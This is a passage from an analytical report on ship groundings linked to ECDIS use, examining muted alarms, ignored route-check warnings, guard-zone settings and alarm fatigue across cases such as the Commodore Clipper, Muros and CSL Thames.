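Andrew Moll and Oessur Hilduberg, then the heads of the British and Danish investigation branches, made the same criticism of ECDIS in general. They wrote jointly in DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* that most of its automatic warnings "lacked the granularity for navigation in pilotage waters". In the Little Russel, the guard zone could not be made as narrow as the safe water.

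A good display might still have helped. A danger line drawn for 1515 would have shown the officers where the safe water ended, which was the one thing they did not know. But somebody would have had to calculate the 6.3 metres before drawing the line, and that calculation alone would have ruled out passing over the shoal. The calculation could also have led the master to use the Big Russel or wait for more tide.

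### The cross-track alarm

One warning, the cross-track alarm, did distinguish safe water from unsafe water. Its limits on this part of the route were 50 yards to the left of the planned track and 120 yards to the right. The left-hand limit matched the width of the safe water, and the ship would not have grounded if it had stayed within them.

The cross-track alarm appeared on the ECDIS at 1504 and stayed active until the grounding, more than 11 minutes later. It made no sound, and the bridge team did not respond. MAIB concluded that the alarm could have alerted them to the danger if they had understood what crossing the limit meant.

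It is less clear that the officers would have learned anything from the alarm. The master already knew he was off the line and was trying to get back. The alarm had also come on at 1504, six minutes before he began the turn that took the ship across the transit, so nothing changed on the screen when the deviation became dangerous. To recognise the danger, the officers needed to know that the left-hand limit was also the edge of the safe water. The company's route specified no cross-track distances, and the crew did not adjust the distances in use for the tide.

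Only the master had a good view of the alarm. The chief officer, who was there to support and check him, could not use the ECDIS from the port chair. He would at least have heard an audible alarm. He might have asked about it, or the master might have silenced it and carried on.

### Why the company silenced its fleet

The alarm was silent because Condor had allowed its masters to disable the sound on all its ships, though it left the visual alarms on. The masters had complained about the alarms after the *Commodore Clipper* began using its ECDIS as the primary means of navigation in August 2013. The alarms sounded so often that bridge teams across the fleet found them a serious distraction. Condor did not tell the Bahamas, where the ship was registered, about the change, although the international performance standard required the alarms to be audible.

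Condor believed that silencing the alarm made its ships safer. MAIB partly agreed, because silencing it can help in a narrow channel with several alert people on the bridge. But Condor had disabled the sound permanently, so there was also no audible alarm on the open sea, when a single officer might be tired or distracted. Research on why crews silence alarms has found the same complaint well beyond this company.

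After the accident, MAIB recommended that Condor improve its use of ECDIS safety features, including the "observation of all alarms". Condor accepted this only in part. It explained that each ship had a single ECDIS, which an officer would have to take out of navigation mode to turn the alarm sound on after leaving pilotage waters, and again to turn it off before the next port. Condor thought this undesirable, so the sound had to be either on or off for the whole passage. The company preferred to keep it off until manufacturers reduced the number of alarms.

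This is a reasonable objection to the equipment, but it does not fully justify muting the alarm. The sound was most disruptive near port, where the bridge was fully manned, but it was most useful at sea, when fewer people were on the bridge. Condor muted it for the whole voyage, and so lost it where it was most useful. MAIB replied that large parts of the industry appeared to have little faith in ECDIS alarms. By April 2017 MAIB had marked the recommendation as implemented, but it did not state whether Condor had restored the sound.

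### Seven inspections

Auditors and inspectors examined the ferry seven times between March 2013 and the accident, including four times after the ECDIS had become the primary means of navigation. They did not identify the missing alarm sound or raise any problem with navigation.

The most recent outside audit took place on 3 June 2014, less than six weeks before the grounding, when a surveyor from the classification society Det Norske Veritas reviewed the ship's watchkeeping, voyage planning and bridge equipment and found them satisfactory. The company's own auditors had visited a month earlier and praised the crew's "very high level of knowledge". Condor's marine manager also made a check voyage on each ship every year and analysed random samples of ECDIS and voyage data ashore.

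MAIB acknowledged that an inspection can only sample a ship's practices and repeated that inspectors had limited experience of ECDIS, but it still thought they should have found the disabled alarm. The company's own auditors had little reason to report the alarm as a fault, since disabling it was company policy. The more serious omission was arguably that no one noticed how close to the rocks the ferry was passing. Anyone could have seen this from the available AIS tracks without knowing the ECDIS menus.

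### How the absence of alarms misled the master

Immediately after the shudder, the master told the two officers to look astern, reduced power to 70 percent and turned left. They saw nothing unusual. The steering and engines were working normally and there were no alarms, so he returned to full speed.

He then telephoned the chief engineer, who said the shudder was worse than anything he had ever experienced. The master replied that the water had been deep enough and that the propellers must have picked up something, such as a string of fishing pots. The chief engineer accepted this and asked a dive team, which was already due to inspect the hull that afternoon, to look at the propellers.

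On the way into harbour, the ferry passed within 100 yards of Grune au Rouge and over the edge of another shoal, the Boue de la Rade. That shoal was also charted at 5.2 metres, so the ship ran almost the same risk again. It berthed, unloaded, held a lifeboat drill and began loading for the next voyage. At about 1700 the divers reported serious damage. The crew then measured the water in the spaces at the bottom of the hull and found flooding. The harbourmaster did not hear of the accident until 1730, more than two hours after it happened.

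The damage was less dangerous than it might have been because the ship's double bottom contained the flooding and the holed ballast tanks were already full of water.

MAIB concluded that the absence of alarms, together with the normal steering and propulsion, had reinforced the master's conviction that he had not grounded. But the absence of alarms was poor evidence, because the bridge would have been just as quiet whether the ship had hit a rock or a string of fishing pots. The ECDIS had no audible alarm, its guard zone was off, its safety contour was too shallow and the echo sounder's alarm was set to zero. The empty spaces in the double bottom had no alarms to detect flooding. The ECDIS was, however, still displaying one alarm, a cross-track warning, when the ship struck.

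His earlier calculation probably mattered more. He had already decided that there was enough water, so he took the quiet on the bridge as confirmation and looked for another cause of the shudder. When the officers found no sign of fishing gear, he should have reconsidered.

### Was this over-reliance on ECDIS?

The accident is a poor example of over-reliance on ECDIS. The master navigated visually, steering by the leading marks and estimating the depth in his head. He would have been safer if he had followed the ECDIS route precisely. The muted alarms, the unused guard zone and the ignored cross-track warning are all examples of disuse.

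The master put too much trust in a charted depth that left a margin of 20 centimetres, when the survey behind it could be wrong by 1.2 metres. But he could have made the same mistake with a paper chart. He also relied too much on the absence of alarms, though only after the ship had struck the rock.

The accident nevertheless appears in lists of ECDIS cases. In its report on the grounding of the *Kaami*, MAIB (2021) placed it under "Similar related accidents with ECDIS issues". The ship insurer Steamship Mutual described it in a bulletin titled *The Importance of ECDIS Training and Good Watch-keeping Practices*. Lack of formal training is a weak explanation, because all the deck officers had completed both the general ECDIS course and the course for their own model. The master's standing orders are more open to criticism. They dated from 2007, before the ship had an ECDIS, and contained no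 advice on using it. They did tell officers always to use parallel indexing (a method of checking the distance from a fixed object by radar) in the Little Russel, but the bridge team had not done so.

### The tide restriction

By the time MAIB published its report in August 2015, Condor had banned its conventional ferries from using the Little Russel when the height of tide was below 4.0 metres. It had also advised its masters on calculating squat and fitted a second ECDIS display at the chief officer's position. St Peter Port's harbour controllers had begun broadcasting the tide and weather to approaching ships.

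The restriction guards against the error even if a master forgets about squat. At the lowest permitted tide and the shallowest depth consistent with the survey, the shoal would have 4.0 + 4.0 = 8.0 metres of water over it. The ferry needs 7.2 metres, or about 7.5 with the higher estimate of squat.

It also makes the chart's coarse contours easier to work with. With 4.0 metres of tide, the safety depth falls to 3.2 metres, or 4.4 metres with the survey error included. The next standard contour is then 5 metres, which was the wrong value on the day of the accident.

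## Why did automatic route checks not stop unsafe routes?

A route check lists dangers for the officer, but it does not necessarily prevent anyone from following the route. The general cargo ship *Muros* grounded on Haisborough Sand at 0248 on 3 December 2016 while following a route that the second officer had changed less than three hours earlier. When she saved the new route, the ECDIS correctly listed the risk of grounding there, but she closed the list without examining it.

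The *Muros* was 90 metres long, had a draught of just over 6 metres and was carrying fertiliser from Teesport, in north-east England, to Rochefort in France. Like the *Ovit*, it used a Maris 900 ECDIS and had no paper charts. Nobody was hurt, but the ship was stuck on the bank for six days and then had to be towed to Rotterdam because its rudder was damaged.

### A route changed on watch

The second officer had planned the voyage in port. The master signed the plan after sailing, as he usually did, and only noticed during his evening watch that it went via the North Hinder junction. He preferred a route further west, through the Sunk traffic separation scheme (a system of one-way shipping lanes), because it was shorter and he knew it better. When the second officer came to the bridge at 2350 to take over the watch, the master told her to change the route. He left the bridge at about 0010.

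By 0025 she had finished and altered the autopilot heading to follow the new track. She had dragged four waypoints to the west with the mouse, a method MAIB considered quick and generally accepted. She then scrolled along the route from south to north. The display was in its night colours, blue inside the safety contour and black outside it.

Near Cross Sand, a bank south of Haisborough Sand, the line seemed to run close to the blue area. She zoomed in, and the more detailed chart showed the line more than a mile clear of the shallow water. She zoomed out and carried on north. The line seemed to pass about as close to Haisborough Sand, but this time she did not zoom in, because she assumed the real margin would again be larger than it looked. The line actually ran directly over the bank.

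### One contour in two places

MAIB repeated her check on another Maris 900 at a training centre in Cowes. With the display zoomed out, the ECDIS used a 1:700,000 cell, on which the track near Cross Sand crossed the 10-metre contour. Zooming in switched it to a 1:90,000 cell, which drew the same contour further south-west, over 2 nautical miles from the track.

Two nautical miles is 3,704 metres, which takes up very little room on the smaller-scale chart:

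at 1:700,000: 3,704 m ÷ 700,000 = 5 millimetres

at 1:90,000: 3,704 m ÷ 90,000 = 41 millimetres.

Cartographers have to simplify a contour to draw it at 1:700,000, and the resulting error varies in size and direction from place to place. The second officer treated the difference she had found at Cross Sand as if it applied along the whole coast. Her first check probably made the second mistake more likely, because she had just seen the small-scale chart exaggerate a danger. The ECDIS would have indicated the change of cell as she zoomed, but she either missed this or did not realise what it meant.

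Zooming in can also mislead. The container ship *Kea Trader* grounded in the South Pacific in 2017 after a minor route change took it over an isolated danger. According to the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), the crew had zoomed in, possibly beyond the scale of the chart, and the danger symbol then appeared to lie outside the track. Checking each leg on the most detailed chart at its own scale guards against zooming in too little or too far. But Marine Link's *Many Bridge Teams Struggle with ECDIS Functions* (2026) reports that nearly half of the bridge teams assessed by the insurer NorthStandard did not give priority to the correct chart scale when planning.

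### More than 3,000 warnings

The Maris 900 ran its route check automatically when the second officer saved the new route. She cleared the window, made the route active, and printed and signed the plan. When MAIB's inspectors opened the check page a week later, they found over 3,000 warnings, including the one for Haisborough Sand.

The list of warnings was so long because the ECDIS had checked the whole voyage, from the berth in Teesport to the berth in Rochefort. The second officer assumed that the warnings came mainly from the port approaches, which was a reasonable guess for most of them. *ECDIS* (2023), a paper by Cunningham and Smith for the Honourable Company of Master Mariners, argued that any port entry produces alerts for anchorages, buoyed areas and precautionary areas, which a ship has to pass to reach its berth. Cunningham and Smith had used several makers' systems and found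 it very hard to create a route on any of them without many alerts.

A good route therefore also produces a long list, so an officer can learn almost nothing from the list's length about whether the route is safe. Reading the full list was hardly practical, because 3,000 warnings at five seconds each would take over four hours, longer than the second officer's watch.

MAIB found that she could use the menus well and knew the system's functions. She did not routinely use the route check because so many of the dangers it listed seemed irrelevant or trivial. On the *Ovit*, by contrast, the officers had misunderstood the words on the same page.

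The best argument against her decision is that she also knew how to run the check on individual legs. If she had checked only the legs she had altered, she would have left out both ports and had a much shorter list to read, but she preferred to rely on a visual check. The software could also have shortened the list by showing only warnings that were new since the last version of the route. The port sections had not changed, so this would have removed most of the clutter.

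Accident statistics can miss cases in which a route check produced a correct warning that nobody read. *De vanligaste handhavandefel av ECDIS* (Frisk and Friberg, 2024), a Swedish student thesis on the most common ECDIS operating errors, counted the errors in 12 groundings between 2011 and 2021, including that of the *Muros*. It recorded two cases in which nobody had run a route check. It had no category for unread warnings, so its figure probably understates how often the safeguard failed.

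### The check the master did not make

The ship's procedures required the master to approve every voyage plan, but he never saw the revised one. The second officer left the signed printout at the back of the bridge and began following the route.

MAIB pointed out that the master could have kept the watch until she had finished redrawing the route, or that she could have called him to look at the result. Neither of them seems to have considered this. Instead, she had to redraw the route while also responsible for the watch.

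If the master had checked the original plan before the ship sailed, he would probably have noticed the North Hinder routing, and the second officer could have changed it while she had no watch to keep. MAIB listed several likely reasons why he had not, including time pressure in port and her apparent competence. His confidence in her was understandable, but an independent check is also meant to catch competent officers' mistakes. It is fairly common for masters to omit this check. Frisk and Friberg found that the master had not checked the route in four of their 12 cases.

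### Why no alarm followed

The ship was still more than two hours from the bank. At 0208 the second officer altered the heading to 146 degrees, towards the north-western end of Haisborough Sand. At about 0218 the ship crossed the 10-metre contour into the blue area on the screen. Two minutes later the officer noticed that the speed had dropped to 9.1 knots and thought this odd, since the wind and sea had not changed. The ship grounded 28 minutes later.

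MAIB found it hard to understand why she did not react to the display. It thought her alertness was probably very low at that hour and that she might have fallen asleep for short periods. The watch alarm would not have revealed this because the lookout was resetting it.

The guard zone settings stored in the ECDIS were 40 degrees and 10 minutes. With these values, a working alarm should have sounded at about 0208, ten minutes before the ship reached the contour and 40 minutes before it grounded. To find out why it had not, MAIB entered a similar route into the Maris 900 in Cowes and varied the settings:

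| Guard zone | Safety depth | Alarm when the zone reached the safety contour? |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Any value | No |
| On | Shallower than the safety contour setting | No |
| On | Equal to or deeper than the safety contour setting | Yes |

On the *Muros*, the guard zone was off. Switching it on would not have been enough to produce an alarm, because the safety depth was set to 7 metres and the safety contour to 8.5 metres. According to the operator manual, the safety depth must not be less than the safety contour, but the software accepted the combination. An officer could easily overlook the connection, because the main purpose of the safety depth is to select which soundings appear in bold. Those soundings were no substitute for the contour alarm, because in the tests, a sounding shallower than the safety depth set off an alarm in the guard zone only if the chart data included it as an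 isolated danger.

Separately, somebody had disabled the alarm sound through software that normally only service engineers use. Somebody had also locked the guard zone, contour and depth settings with a password that the deck officers reportedly did not know. Even an officer who understood the faulty combination of settings could not have corrected it without finding the password.

MAIB could not establish who had made these changes or when. The crew had not reported the missing sound as a defect, and they considered the absence of alarms a benefit. The master's rule was to stay out of the blue areas of the chart when outside pilotage waters. Following that rule would have prevented the grounding, but it depended on an alert officer looking at the screen.

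### How other makers' systems differed

MAIB ran similar simulations on four other approved ECDIS models, each from a different manufacturer. Some did not allow the user to set a safety depth shallower than the safety contour, and one had a single value for both. Some did not allow the user to switch off the guard zone. A user could not have created the combination of settings found on the *Muros* on a model with both restrictions.

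Makes of ECDIS also differed in how the shape and size of the guard zone were defined. For example, an officer used to a set whose guard zone was always on could join a ship with another make and wrongly assume that it gave the same protection.

The Furuno FEA-2107, the ECDIS on the *CFL Performer*, had separate safety contour settings for the route check and for the alarm during the voyage, so the check could use a different depth from the alarm. It also let the user save and follow a plan that still had warnings.

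### The same bank in 2008

The *CFL Performer* grounded on Haisborough Sand on 12 May 2008, eight and a half years before the *Muros* did, while carrying bauxite from Suriname to Grimsby. The bank is about 10 miles long and 1 mile wide, and parts of it dry out at low water.

At about 2100 on the evening before the grounding, the master asked the chief officer to shorten the route so that the ship would arrive an hour earlier, in time for high water. MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008) records that the new plan took about five minutes to make, with the master helping to choose the waypoints. The chief officer looked over each leg at a scale of 1:100,000 and noticed that the ship would leave a green buoy near Haisborough Sand on its left, but he did not investigate. The buoy marks the western side of the bank, so a northbound ship with the buoy on its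 left is on the same side of it as the bank.

None of the officers on board in May 2008 had been trained to use an ECDIS. The maker's agent had trained the ship's original officers in November 2007, but the company arranged no training for their replacements. The replacements did not know what the safety contour was for, how to open the route-check page or how to set a guard zone. The operations manual was over 600 pages long.

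The Furuno did give one visible warning by showing the plan's name in red, which according to MAIB meant that the route crossed the safety contour or another danger. But the original plan's name was also red when MAIB examined the ECDIS. That plan used a safety contour of 30 metres, and any route into a shallow port such as Grimsby has to cross the 30-metre line. The red name was therefore no more useful for telling a bad route from an ordinary one than the long list on the *Muros*.

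The second officer was on watch when the ship reached the bank. He was busy preparing for audits and relied on the ECDIS to alert him when to turn or when the ship had left its channel. The master felt the vibration change and asked him to check the depth. The second officer looked at the ECDIS and said there was no cause for concern. He changed the display to 1:50,000 only when the ship had almost stopped, and then saw that the water was too shallow.

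| | *CFL Performer*, 2008 | *Muros*, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from route change to grounding | About 19 hours | Less than 3 hours |
| ECDIS training | None | General course and course for the model |
| Route check | Not used | Ran automatically, but the officer dismissed the list |
| Safety contour on the display | Reportedly 30 m | 10 m |
| Guard zone | Never set | Off, with the settings locked |
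| Echo sounder | Off | Off |
| Master's check of the finished route | None | None |

After the first accident, MAIB recommended compulsory training with an examination. PC Maritime (2009), an ECDIS maker, drew attention to the display, showing that Haisborough Sand did not stand out well with the default 30-metre contour but was very clear with a 10-metre one.

The *Muros* had both remedies. Its second officer had completed general and model-specific courses, and her display used the 10-metre contour. These helped somewhat, since she knew how to check single legs and the bank appeared in a different colour from the safe water. But she still planned a route across the bank after a visual check at the wrong scale. Lack of training is a good explanation of why the officers of the *CFL Performer* did not use the route check, but it doesn't explain why a trained officer found the list not worth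 reading.

The visual check failed on both ships. MAIB thought that the 30-metre contour and small scale had made the bank harder to see on the *CFL Performer*'s display, but that the drying patches would have been visible with any settings. It concluded that the chief officer's check had been cursory. On both ships, a second person looking at the altered legs on a detailed chart would probably have found the mistake within minutes.

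MAIB's approach changed between the two reports. In 2017 it acknowledged that its earlier investigations had concentrated on how well operators could use the system, and it suspected wider problems with the design. After the *Muros* accident, it began its joint study with the Danish investigators instead of making recommendations.

### Blocking an unchecked route

The Australian Border Force cutter *Roebuck Bay* grounded on Henry Reef in 2017, although its ECDIS route check had identified the reef as a danger to the planned route. The guard zone probably gave no alarm because it did not touch the reef's symbol on the chart. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the officers had expected the system not to save a route that crossed a charted danger. This belief gave them some reason to treat a saved route as safe, and it made the warning list seem less important. One possible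 design change is to make the ECDIS reject unsafe routes, as these officers believed it already did.

An absolute ban on loading routes that fail the check would be difficult to apply. With a 30-metre safety contour, it would have prevented the *CFL Performer* from loading any route to Grimsby, safe or unsafe. To block only unsafe routes, the ECDIS would need to distinguish real dangers from the thousands of ordinary features on the way into port. If it could do that reliably, the list of warnings would also be short enough to read.

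A more modest rule is to block a changed route until somebody has run the check. This ensures that routes drawn by an officer or an AI planner are checked, but not that anybody reads the results. The Maris 900 on the *Muros* ran the check automatically, but the ship still ran aground.

The timing of such a block also matters. According to a preliminary report by the ATSB (2026), the cruise ship *Coral Adventurer* was approaching the last waypoint of one route, in the dark off Papua New Guinea on 27 December 2025, when the chief mate tried to switch the ECDIS to the next. He had to run a route check first because somebody had modified the second route, and this delayed him just before a turn. The ship was soon about 200 metres west of its planned track. He then took manual control and turned harder, and the ship crossed the track and grounded on a reef about 160 metres east of it. The preliminary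 findings do not establish how much the delay contributed, but if the crew had run the check when they modified the route, the chief mate would not have had to do it while approaching a turn.

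## Why do officers silence or ignore the alarms?

Officers silence or ignore ECDIS alarms mainly because few alarms require action, and because they are most frequent when the bridge is busiest. As a result, officers also miss the rare alarm that matters. DMAIB lists 15 groundings in which the settings or use of the ECDIS contributed, and in 8 of them the audible alarm was off, muted or not working. In the 12 cases Frisk and Friberg studied, some of which are the same accidents, the most common error was an audible alarm that the crew had deliberately turned off or knew to be broken.

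These figures do not show that a silent alarm makes a grounding more likely. If half of all ships sail with the sound off, about half of groundings will involve a silent alarm even if the sound makes no difference. Testing whether it does requires knowing how often the alarm is silent on ships that do not run aground.

### The joint study

This was one reason MAIB and DMAIB carried out their joint study, published in September 2021. They wanted to know whether habits they kept seeing in accident investigations were common across the industry. According to MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*, the researchers interviewed 155 ECDIS users and made observations on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. Schliemann-Haug (2024), in *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, adds that the voyages lasted four days,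 the interviews took an hour and the ships had ECDIS sets from eight makers. The researchers also spoke to pilots, ship managers and five manufacturers.

Alerts were the most common annoyance among all the users. Some officers removed the alarm by leaving its settings blank, muting it or, where the software did not allow muting, physically disabling the sounder. Others left the sound on and pressed "acknowledge" without checking the cause, which DMAIB calls "normalising" the alarm.

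In principle, officers could instead adjust the settings as the ship moves from open sea to harbour, so that only useful alarms sound, but the researchers rarely saw this. Some alarms, such as those for certain isolated dangers, sounded regardless of the settings. The charts often lacked a contour at a useful depth, company manuals prescribed fixed values, and some officers were afraid to change a setting in case they could not restore it.

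According to the study's executive summary (reproduced by Maritime Cyprus), officers on ships that officially navigated on paper actually steered by the ECDIS and plotted positions on the paper chart "for the record". But because the ECDIS was officially only an aid, they often ignored its safety features, including the guard zone.

The same officers trusted the position on the screen, sometimes more than they should have. They had been trained to keep checking it by other means, but they rarely found a significant discrepancy. They had learned from experience that the position was nearly always right and the alarms were nearly always irrelevant.

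The joint study is qualitative, so it is better evidence of why officers silence alarms than of how many do. The two chief investigators stated that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts", but 31 ships in European waters are not a random sample of the world fleet. The interviewers also worked for accident investigation bodies, so an officer might hesitate to tell them about a muted alarm. Schliemann-Haug, who studied ship alarms for the classification society Lloyd's Register, warned that people working from contract to contract may not feel able to be candid. If officers in the joint study held back, silencing is probably more common than they reported.

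In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners' Club, quoted by DMAIB, 45 percent of respondents agreed that repeated alarms for no apparent reason led crews to silence alarms without investigating them. The figure was 44 percent among masters, 41 percent among chief officers, 48 percent among second officers and 60 percent among third officers. These figures count the people who say this happens, so they don't show what share of alarms crews ignore.

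### Counting the alarms

Schliemann-Haug's team stood on the bridges of two passenger ships and wrote down every alarm with pen and paper. The ships were sisters, less than three years old, and met the newer standard for managing bridge alerts. Each recording covered a voyage of nearly 16 hours in calm weather and good visibility. The table compares the alarms per hour, from all bridge equipment, with the averages that earlier researchers had recorded on three passenger ships:

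| Waters | Earlier study, 2004 | First ship | Second ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 3.2 | 14.7 | 4.3 |
| Coastal | 10.8 | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| Harbour, anchorage or pilotage | 26.2 | 41.6 | 14.2 |

Schliemann-Haug averaged the figures for the two new ships and concluded that alarms in the open sea had roughly tripled in 20 years. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the increase comes almost entirely from the first ship. On the second, alarms sounded about as often as on the older ships in the open sea, and less often near port.

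The first of the two sister ships had 352 alarms on its voyage, and the second had 105. The first used the ECDIS and radar settings that the company prescribed, while the captain of the second had ordered more relaxed ones. The first ship also left through a long, enclosed harbour entrance and met slightly more traffic, so the settings may not explain the whole difference. Still, a captain may be able to avoid a large share of the alarms by relaxing the company's settings.

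The team made a third recording on the first ship as it passed through the Strait of Gibraltar at night. The team counted 163 alarms in 2 hours and 41 minutes, about one a minute, nearly all from the ECDIS and radars. The two officers on watch thought there had been 50 to 70. The officers navigated mainly by looking out of the windows, while a quartermaster (a rating who steers and keeps lookout) went round muting the alarms. The observers thought the officers were right to look outside.

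Engineers also underestimate how many alarms they hear. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* describes a large cruise ship that averaged 105 alarms an hour, where the engineering officers had guessed 22. Surveys that ask crews how many alarms they hear are therefore likely to undercount them.

The captain of one of the world's ten largest cruise ships wrote to Schliemann-Haug's team that the navigation equipment on the ship's bridge had sounded 2,748 alarms in 14 days, an average of 196 a day. The worst alarm sounded when the ship left its route corridor, the band set by the cross-track distance. The company required a corridor right up to the pier, and during arrivals this alarm sounded every 10 to 15 seconds. It came from 12 displays, slightly out of sync, at over 85 decibels on a bridge where the background noise was 55 to 60. The helmsman could not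 always hear the steering orders. The captain wrote that on earlier equipment, about the only remedy had been to put electrical tape over the buzzer.

The number of possible alarms grows as makers connect more equipment. In a 2008 paper reviewed by Schliemann-Haug, Baldauf and colleagues found 44 different alarms on a stand-alone ECDIS, 108 when it was linked to AIS and the radar's tracking function, and 173 on a fully integrated navigation system. When equipment is connected, one mistake or passing ship can set off alarms in several places.

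Officers are supposed to sort the urgent alerts from the rest. Admiralty (2026) suggests that the distinction between alarms and silent indications can help them set priorities on a busy watch. But in Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, a summary of some 5,000 assessments of bridge teams, half of the respondents had trouble telling alarms from lesser alerts. More teaching might not help much, because none of the officers in Schliemann-Haug's interviews used the official categories, even after the interviewers had pointed them out, and they considered anything that beeped and flashed an alarm.

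The newest and largest dataset comes mainly from engine rooms. Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) analyses more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships and judges that most had little operational value. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) gives the highest rate as about 2,600 alarms a day, on a cruise ship. These figures support the general complaint, but they do not measure how often an ECDIS is right.

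Watchkeepers are less dismissive of alarms than one would expect from the counts. Schliemann-Haug's team surveyed 65 of them on 15 ships, 30 from the bridge and the rest mainly from the engine room. Of these, 54 said that most or all of their alarms were useful, but the respondents judged that only about three of their ten most typical alarms required action. During a major fault or a demanding operation, 30 of the 65 said, they always or mostly had to accept alarms without time to read them.

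### The arithmetic of rare dangers

Even a fairly accurate alarm will be wrong most of the time if the danger it warns of is rare. Three numbers determine how often an alarm is real. To define them, it helps to divide the time on watch into short periods of equal length:

- The base rate, *b*, is the share of periods in which the ship is really heading for the ground.
- The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those dangerous periods in which the alarm sounds.
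- The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of the safe periods in which it sounds anyway.

The share of alarms that are real is then:

real share = (b × d) ÷ [(b × d) + (1 − b) × f].

The following numbers are invented. Suppose each period lasts ten minutes, the ship is heading for the ground in 1 period out of 10,000, the alarm detects 90 percent of these dangers, and it sounds in 5 percent of the safe periods:

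(0.0001 × 0.9) ÷ [(0.0001 × 0.9) + (0.9999 × 0.05)] = 0.0018.

About 1 alarm in 560 is real. Ten thousand periods are about 1,670 hours, or seven months for an officer who stands two four-hour watches a day. In that time the officer hears about 500 false alarms and perhaps one real one. This imaginary ship has relatively few false alarms, one every 3 hours and 20 minutes.

Detecting more dangers would hardly change how often an officer's alarm is real. Even if the alarm caught every danger, only 1 alarm in 500 would be real. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.5 percent would raise the share of real alarms to about 1 in 57. So a maker who wants officers to believe the alarm gains far more from removing false alarms than from catching the last few dangers. But the simplest ways to remove false alarms, such as shortening the guard zone, can also remove real ones.

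"False" here includes alarms that are technically correct but require no action, such as one for crossing a 30-metre safety contour into water that is still deep enough for the ship.

The formula explains why officers stop expecting alarms to be real, but whether they should ignore them depends on how many there are and what else the officer has to do. If the officer in the example took ten seconds to check each alarm, the checks would take less than an hour and a half over seven months, which is little time for a good chance of preventing a grounding. During the cruise ship's arrivals, with an alarm every 10 to 15 seconds, the same ten-second checks would take up most of the officer's time.

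There is also a limit to how consistently officers can act on a calculation like this. An officer who has checked 500 alarms and found nothing has to check the next one just as carefully, perhaps at three in the morning.

### Why is the sound still off at sea?

The ferry company Condor muted its alarms because they were too noisy near port, but this also silenced them at sea, where they were most useful. DMAIB saw the same problem beyond Condor. It accepted that silencing or ignoring alarms might work well enough in pilotage waters with a full bridge team.

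However, the accidents it listed tended to happen in coastal and open waters, where a single officer may be tired, bored or busy with something else. There are also fewer alarms there, and DMAIB found it "difficult to understand" why crews disabled or disregarded them in these conditions.

Two accidents on the list show why alarms need to be audible. In 2013 the officer of the watch on the *Dart* fell asleep off Norway, and the ship left its planned route and grounded. The audible alarm was not working, and a message on a screen would not wake a sleeping officer. In 2017 the container ship *Umm Salal* grounded on One Fathom Bank, off Malaysia. Its officer was concentrating on other ships and had briefly left the bridge for the chart room. The crew had switched off the audible alarms because they sounded continuously.

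The most likely explanation is that crews silence the alarm for the harbour and it then stays silent at sea. Tape put over a buzzer in harbour still muffles it at sea. Condor's officers had no easy way to turn the sound back on at sea, and the *Roebuck Bay*'s buzzer was permanently muted. Even where the software makes it easy to turn the sound back on, someone has to remember to do it after the pilot leaves, and many of the officers in the joint study avoided changing settings under way.

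Alarms are also frequent on the open sea. The two ships Schliemann-Haug studied averaged 9.5 an hour there, or about one every six minutes. That is a third of the rate near port, but it is enough to maintain the habit of pressing the button without looking.

The officer was not always alone on the bridge. The *Commodore Clipper* had four people on the bridge when it struck a rock, and pilots were on board two other ships on DMAIB's list, the *Molly Manx* and the *Vasco de Gama*. On the *CSL Thames*, the master was in the same room, but one officer was navigating alone.

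### The CSL Thames

The bulk carrier *CSL Thames* left Glensanda, in western Scotland, on the morning of 9 August 2011, carrying 28,962 tonnes of crushed stone to Wilhelmshaven, Germany. Its route passed through the Sound of Mull, a strait that leaves a large ship little room. Visibility was good. MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012) gives the sequence of events.

At 1006 the master handed the navigation to the third officer, turned up the music on a portable CD player and went to the back of the bridge to send routine departure messages. A helmsman was also on the bridge. The third officer stood facing the radar and had to turn to his right to see the ECDIS.

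At 1010 he saw on the ECDIS that the next turn was about a mile ahead. He could also see a sailing vessel, which he expected to meet on the new course of 314 degrees. He wanted to pass with it on his left, so he started the turn early and continued to the right beyond 314 degrees. At 1018 he saw another small vessel straight ahead and turned further, to 324 degrees. He had not checked what lay beyond the two vessels on that heading.

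At about the same time, the guard zone touched the safety contour and the ECDIS displayed a silent alarm. The third officer was watching the traffic through the windows and on the radar, and he did not see it. At 1021 he sounded two blasts on the ship's whistle to warn the small vessel, which passed clear two minutes later. At 1025 the ship ran over the bottom at about 12 knots. Nobody was hurt, but the contact lasted 16 seconds and opened a three-metre crack in the hull, which flooded a ballast tank.

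If the third officer had simply followed the planned route, both vessels would have passed clear on his right.

The alarm was correct and came about seven minutes before the grounding. There were probably few others, because the guard zone was too narrow to touch much outside the ship's path. The zone reached ten minutes ahead, which is 2 nautical miles at 12 knots, but extended only one degree to either side of the ship's track, so it was about 130 metres wide at its far end.

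The 10-metre safety contour was too shallow for the ship even with the tide included. With a draught of 10.63 metres, an estimated squat of 0.9 metres and a tide of 1.4 metres, the shallowest charted depth in which it could float was:

10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 metres.

The ship would therefore have touched bottom just before crossing the contour. This was a serious mistake, but it mattered less than the lack of an audible alarm, because the guard zone still detected the contour well in advance.

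The ECDIS alarm should have sounded through the ship's general bridge alarm system, but MAIB found it disconnected. DMAIB's later list describes the alarm as "disabled", which suggests that somebody on board had silenced it. MAIB did not establish this, but it found that neither the master nor the other officers had questioned why their ECDIS never made a sound. They had all taken a general 40-hour course, but nobody had trained them on this model, and the company had given them no instructions for it.

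The *CSL Thames* is therefore good evidence of the harm a silent alarm can do, but poor evidence that alarm fatigue caused the silence. It also shows that a crew can both ignore an aid and rely on it. The third officer knew that the guard zone was supposed to warn him of shallow water, so he felt no need to check the ship's position for 15 minutes, but the alarm could not sound. An officer who knew that there was no alarm would have had more reason to look at the chart.

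It is uncertain whether a working buzzer would have saved the ship. Unlike a message on the screen, it could have reached the master as well as the third officer. But MAIB thought the music might have drowned it out, and the master had also failed to respond to the whistle, which should have alerted him that something was wrong.

### Is it just indiscipline?

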